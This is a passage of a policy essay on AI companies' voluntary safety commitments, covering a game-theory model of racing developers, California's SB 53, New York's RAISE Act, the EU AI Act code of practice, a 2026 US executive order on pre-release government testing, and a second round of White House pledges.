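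In later research, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) compared members' plants with statistically similar plants owned by non-members, and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But in a companion study, they found that membership cut industrial accidents by more than two thirds. Accidents are visible and expensive for the company that has them, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours. If that explains the difference, AI companies are likely to keep promises that protect their own business, such as guarding model weights, better than promises that protect other people.

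Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, used a mathematical model to ask when pledges would work. Two teams race for a prize. A careful team moves at speed 1, and a careless one at a higher speed $s$ but with a probability $p$ of a disaster that costs it everything. If both are careless, they reach the prize $s$ times sooner and keep it with probability $1-p$. Leaving aside small costs along the way, carelessness pays for the two together when

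$$s(1-p) > 1, \quad \text{or} \quad p < 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

With $s = 1.5$, that means a risk below 33%. But a careless team racing a careful one takes the whole prize instead of half, so each team is tempted to be careless at higher risks too. In the model, both teams are careless until $p$ reaches $1 - 1/(3s)$, which is 78%. Between 33% and 78%, they end up careless even though both would be better off if both were careful.

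Punishing all carelessness fixes this, but it also suppresses risk-taking at risks below 33%, where speed is beneficial in the model. Han and colleagues therefore let teams choose whether to pledge. Teams that pledge and then cheat are slowed down as a penalty, while teams that never pledged are not punished. In their short race, pledges with penalties improved the outcome across the range of risks.

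AI companies' pledges have no such penalties, so this result is not evidence for them. The penalty in the model is there to deter a type of team that pledges and always cheats. The model's careful teams are careful only when their rival has pledged too. This resembles OpenAI's clause about less careful competitors, except that OpenAI decides for itself when a rival's conduct releases it. Another problem with using the model for public policy is that disaster harms only the careless team. If it also harmed outsiders, carelessness would stop being worth it at a much lower risk than 33%.

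### Promises that became law

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, added a penalty that the voluntary commitments lacked. Since January 2026 the largest developers have had to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody's life is in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

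SB 53 leaves the content of the framework mostly to the company. A developer that wants weaker safeguards can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore have allowed OpenAI and Anthropic to make most of their revisions, but not to keep the old text on their websites while ignoring it. Rost adds that the state cannot use the law to stop a launch.

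New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. The legislature passed a stronger version in June 2025 that would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December. The signed version applies from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. CIO Dive reported that Illinois legislators sent their governor a bill in 2026 with much the same oversight, plus outside audits of model safety.

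The EU supplements its AI Act with a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the Act and show that it does so by other means, and the Commission can fine it for violations.

Each of these laws leaves some developers out.

| Law | Developers with the full safety duties | Developers left out |
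|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Those that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and earn over $500 million a year | Those earning less need no framework but must still report incidents; those below the computing limit have no such duties |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers, with limits close to California's | Smaller developers |
| EU AI Act | Those with a model trained on more than $10^{25}$ operations, whatever they earn | Those below the limit, unless the Commission designates the model |

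The revenue limit exempts start-ups until they grow, like the exception for young firms in the EU's copyright directive. But a model's danger does not depend on its maker's income. A new company with billions from investors but few customers could train one of the world's most capable models without California requiring it to write a framework.

The computing limit has the opposite problem, because it gets weaker with time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, a model that took $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations at the start of 2026 would take about $3 \times 10^{25}$ two years later. A developer could then build an equally capable model without triggering California's limit, though such a model would still exceed the EU's limit until about 2029. From January 2027 a state agency must advise California's legislature every year on whether to update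 the definitions, but any update requires the legislature to act. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the limit without a new law.

Supporters of voluntary commitments can cite this history as their best evidence. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, the Seoul promise spread the idea, and California required frameworks by law 28 months after the first one. Congress, by contrast, took 20 years to act against the exemption for old power plants. Wang and colleagues, who criticize the pledges, agree that voluntary measures let companies try different methods. Regulators in 2023 could hardly have specified tests for dangerous abilities that barely existed. CIO Dive also reported that OpenAI had documented its protocols in the terms of California's act, so company protocols now draw on the law too.

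The laws required little beyond what the companies were already doing. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which demanded little new of it and bound competitors that had promised less. Companies with frameworks had a reason to support a law requiring frameworks and to oppose one that specified what a framework must achieve. The companies' promises gave legislators a method, but probably also limited how strict a law they could pass. Congress may still override these state laws.

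### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for the most capable AI models. The National Security Agency would secretly test models' hacking abilities and decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

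The 30 days end at that first limited release, so the public may wait longer. If partners then had access for two weeks before everyone else, the government would have had the model for about 44 days by the public release. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer could not sue if officials took 60 days. It has no end date, and it expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence.

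Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warned that the voluntary steps "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". This happened within ten days. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reported that the ban included foreigners in the United States. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

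On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, explaining that the government had asked it to. It got approval for a broad launch in July. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that White House officials were meanwhile pressing Meta to submit its models for review.

In August, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing without a law and that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. He returned to the subject in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for the legal publication Lawfare. The think tank opposes the administration, and the two pieces count as one opinion because Conner wrote both. He concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

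Under a licensing system, a company may not sell until the government agrees. The order contains no such rule, and no developer has yet tested it by releasing a covered model without taking part. OpenAI's delay is the best evidence for Conner's view, because the company gave up a planned public launch at the government's request, two weeks after a rival had lost its products. A company would be unwise to treat such a request as optional.

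Lawyers writing in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit scheme with no basis in statute. That is probably true of a general requirement. But export-control law already lets the Commerce Department restrict particular products, and Congress exempted most decisions under that law from ordinary court review. Blocking one model at a time therefore carries less legal risk for the government than announcing a rule for all of them. Another Just Security article makes the opposite complaint, that a voluntary scheme doesn't bind developers who don't want to take part. Both can be true, since a company that cooperates may face delays without clear rules while one that the government overlooks faces no constraints.

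This is government by threat, which Wu defended and Brito attacked. Wu's defence fits the first weeks, when officials had just learned how well the new models could hack, but it gets weaker with every month in which the government could have proposed a rule and didn't. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the result as a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

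Officials finished the framework in early August and discussed it with the leading companies at the White House, but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the secrecy annoyed smaller AI developers. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in October Conner was still asking which models it covered and who had access to it. Wang and colleagues could grade the 2023 promises because they were public, but nobody outside the government and the participating companies can grade this framework.

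### A second round of promises

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that they promised to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, accept independent audits, and have a board committee review progress. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball describes it as a stopgap in place of federal legislation, which the president opposes and Congress cannot agree on.

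Five of the six signatories had signed the 2023 commitments, which were also a stopgap until federal legislation. The White House in effect renewed that arrangement under a president who did not want the law it was supposed to lead to. The original reason for accepting promises was that binding rules were coming. Trump instead argued that the models are too complex for outsiders to inspect. That argument is hard to reconcile with a commitment to independent audits, and it would justify relying on promises for as long as the models stay complex.

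One improvement in the new text is its promise of an outside audit, which is easier to check than most of the 2023 promises because an audit either happens or it doesn't, and an auditor can refuse to sign a favourable report. The promise's value depends on whether the companies let auditors publish their findings and on who chooses and pays the auditors. The first reports will show this if the companies release them.
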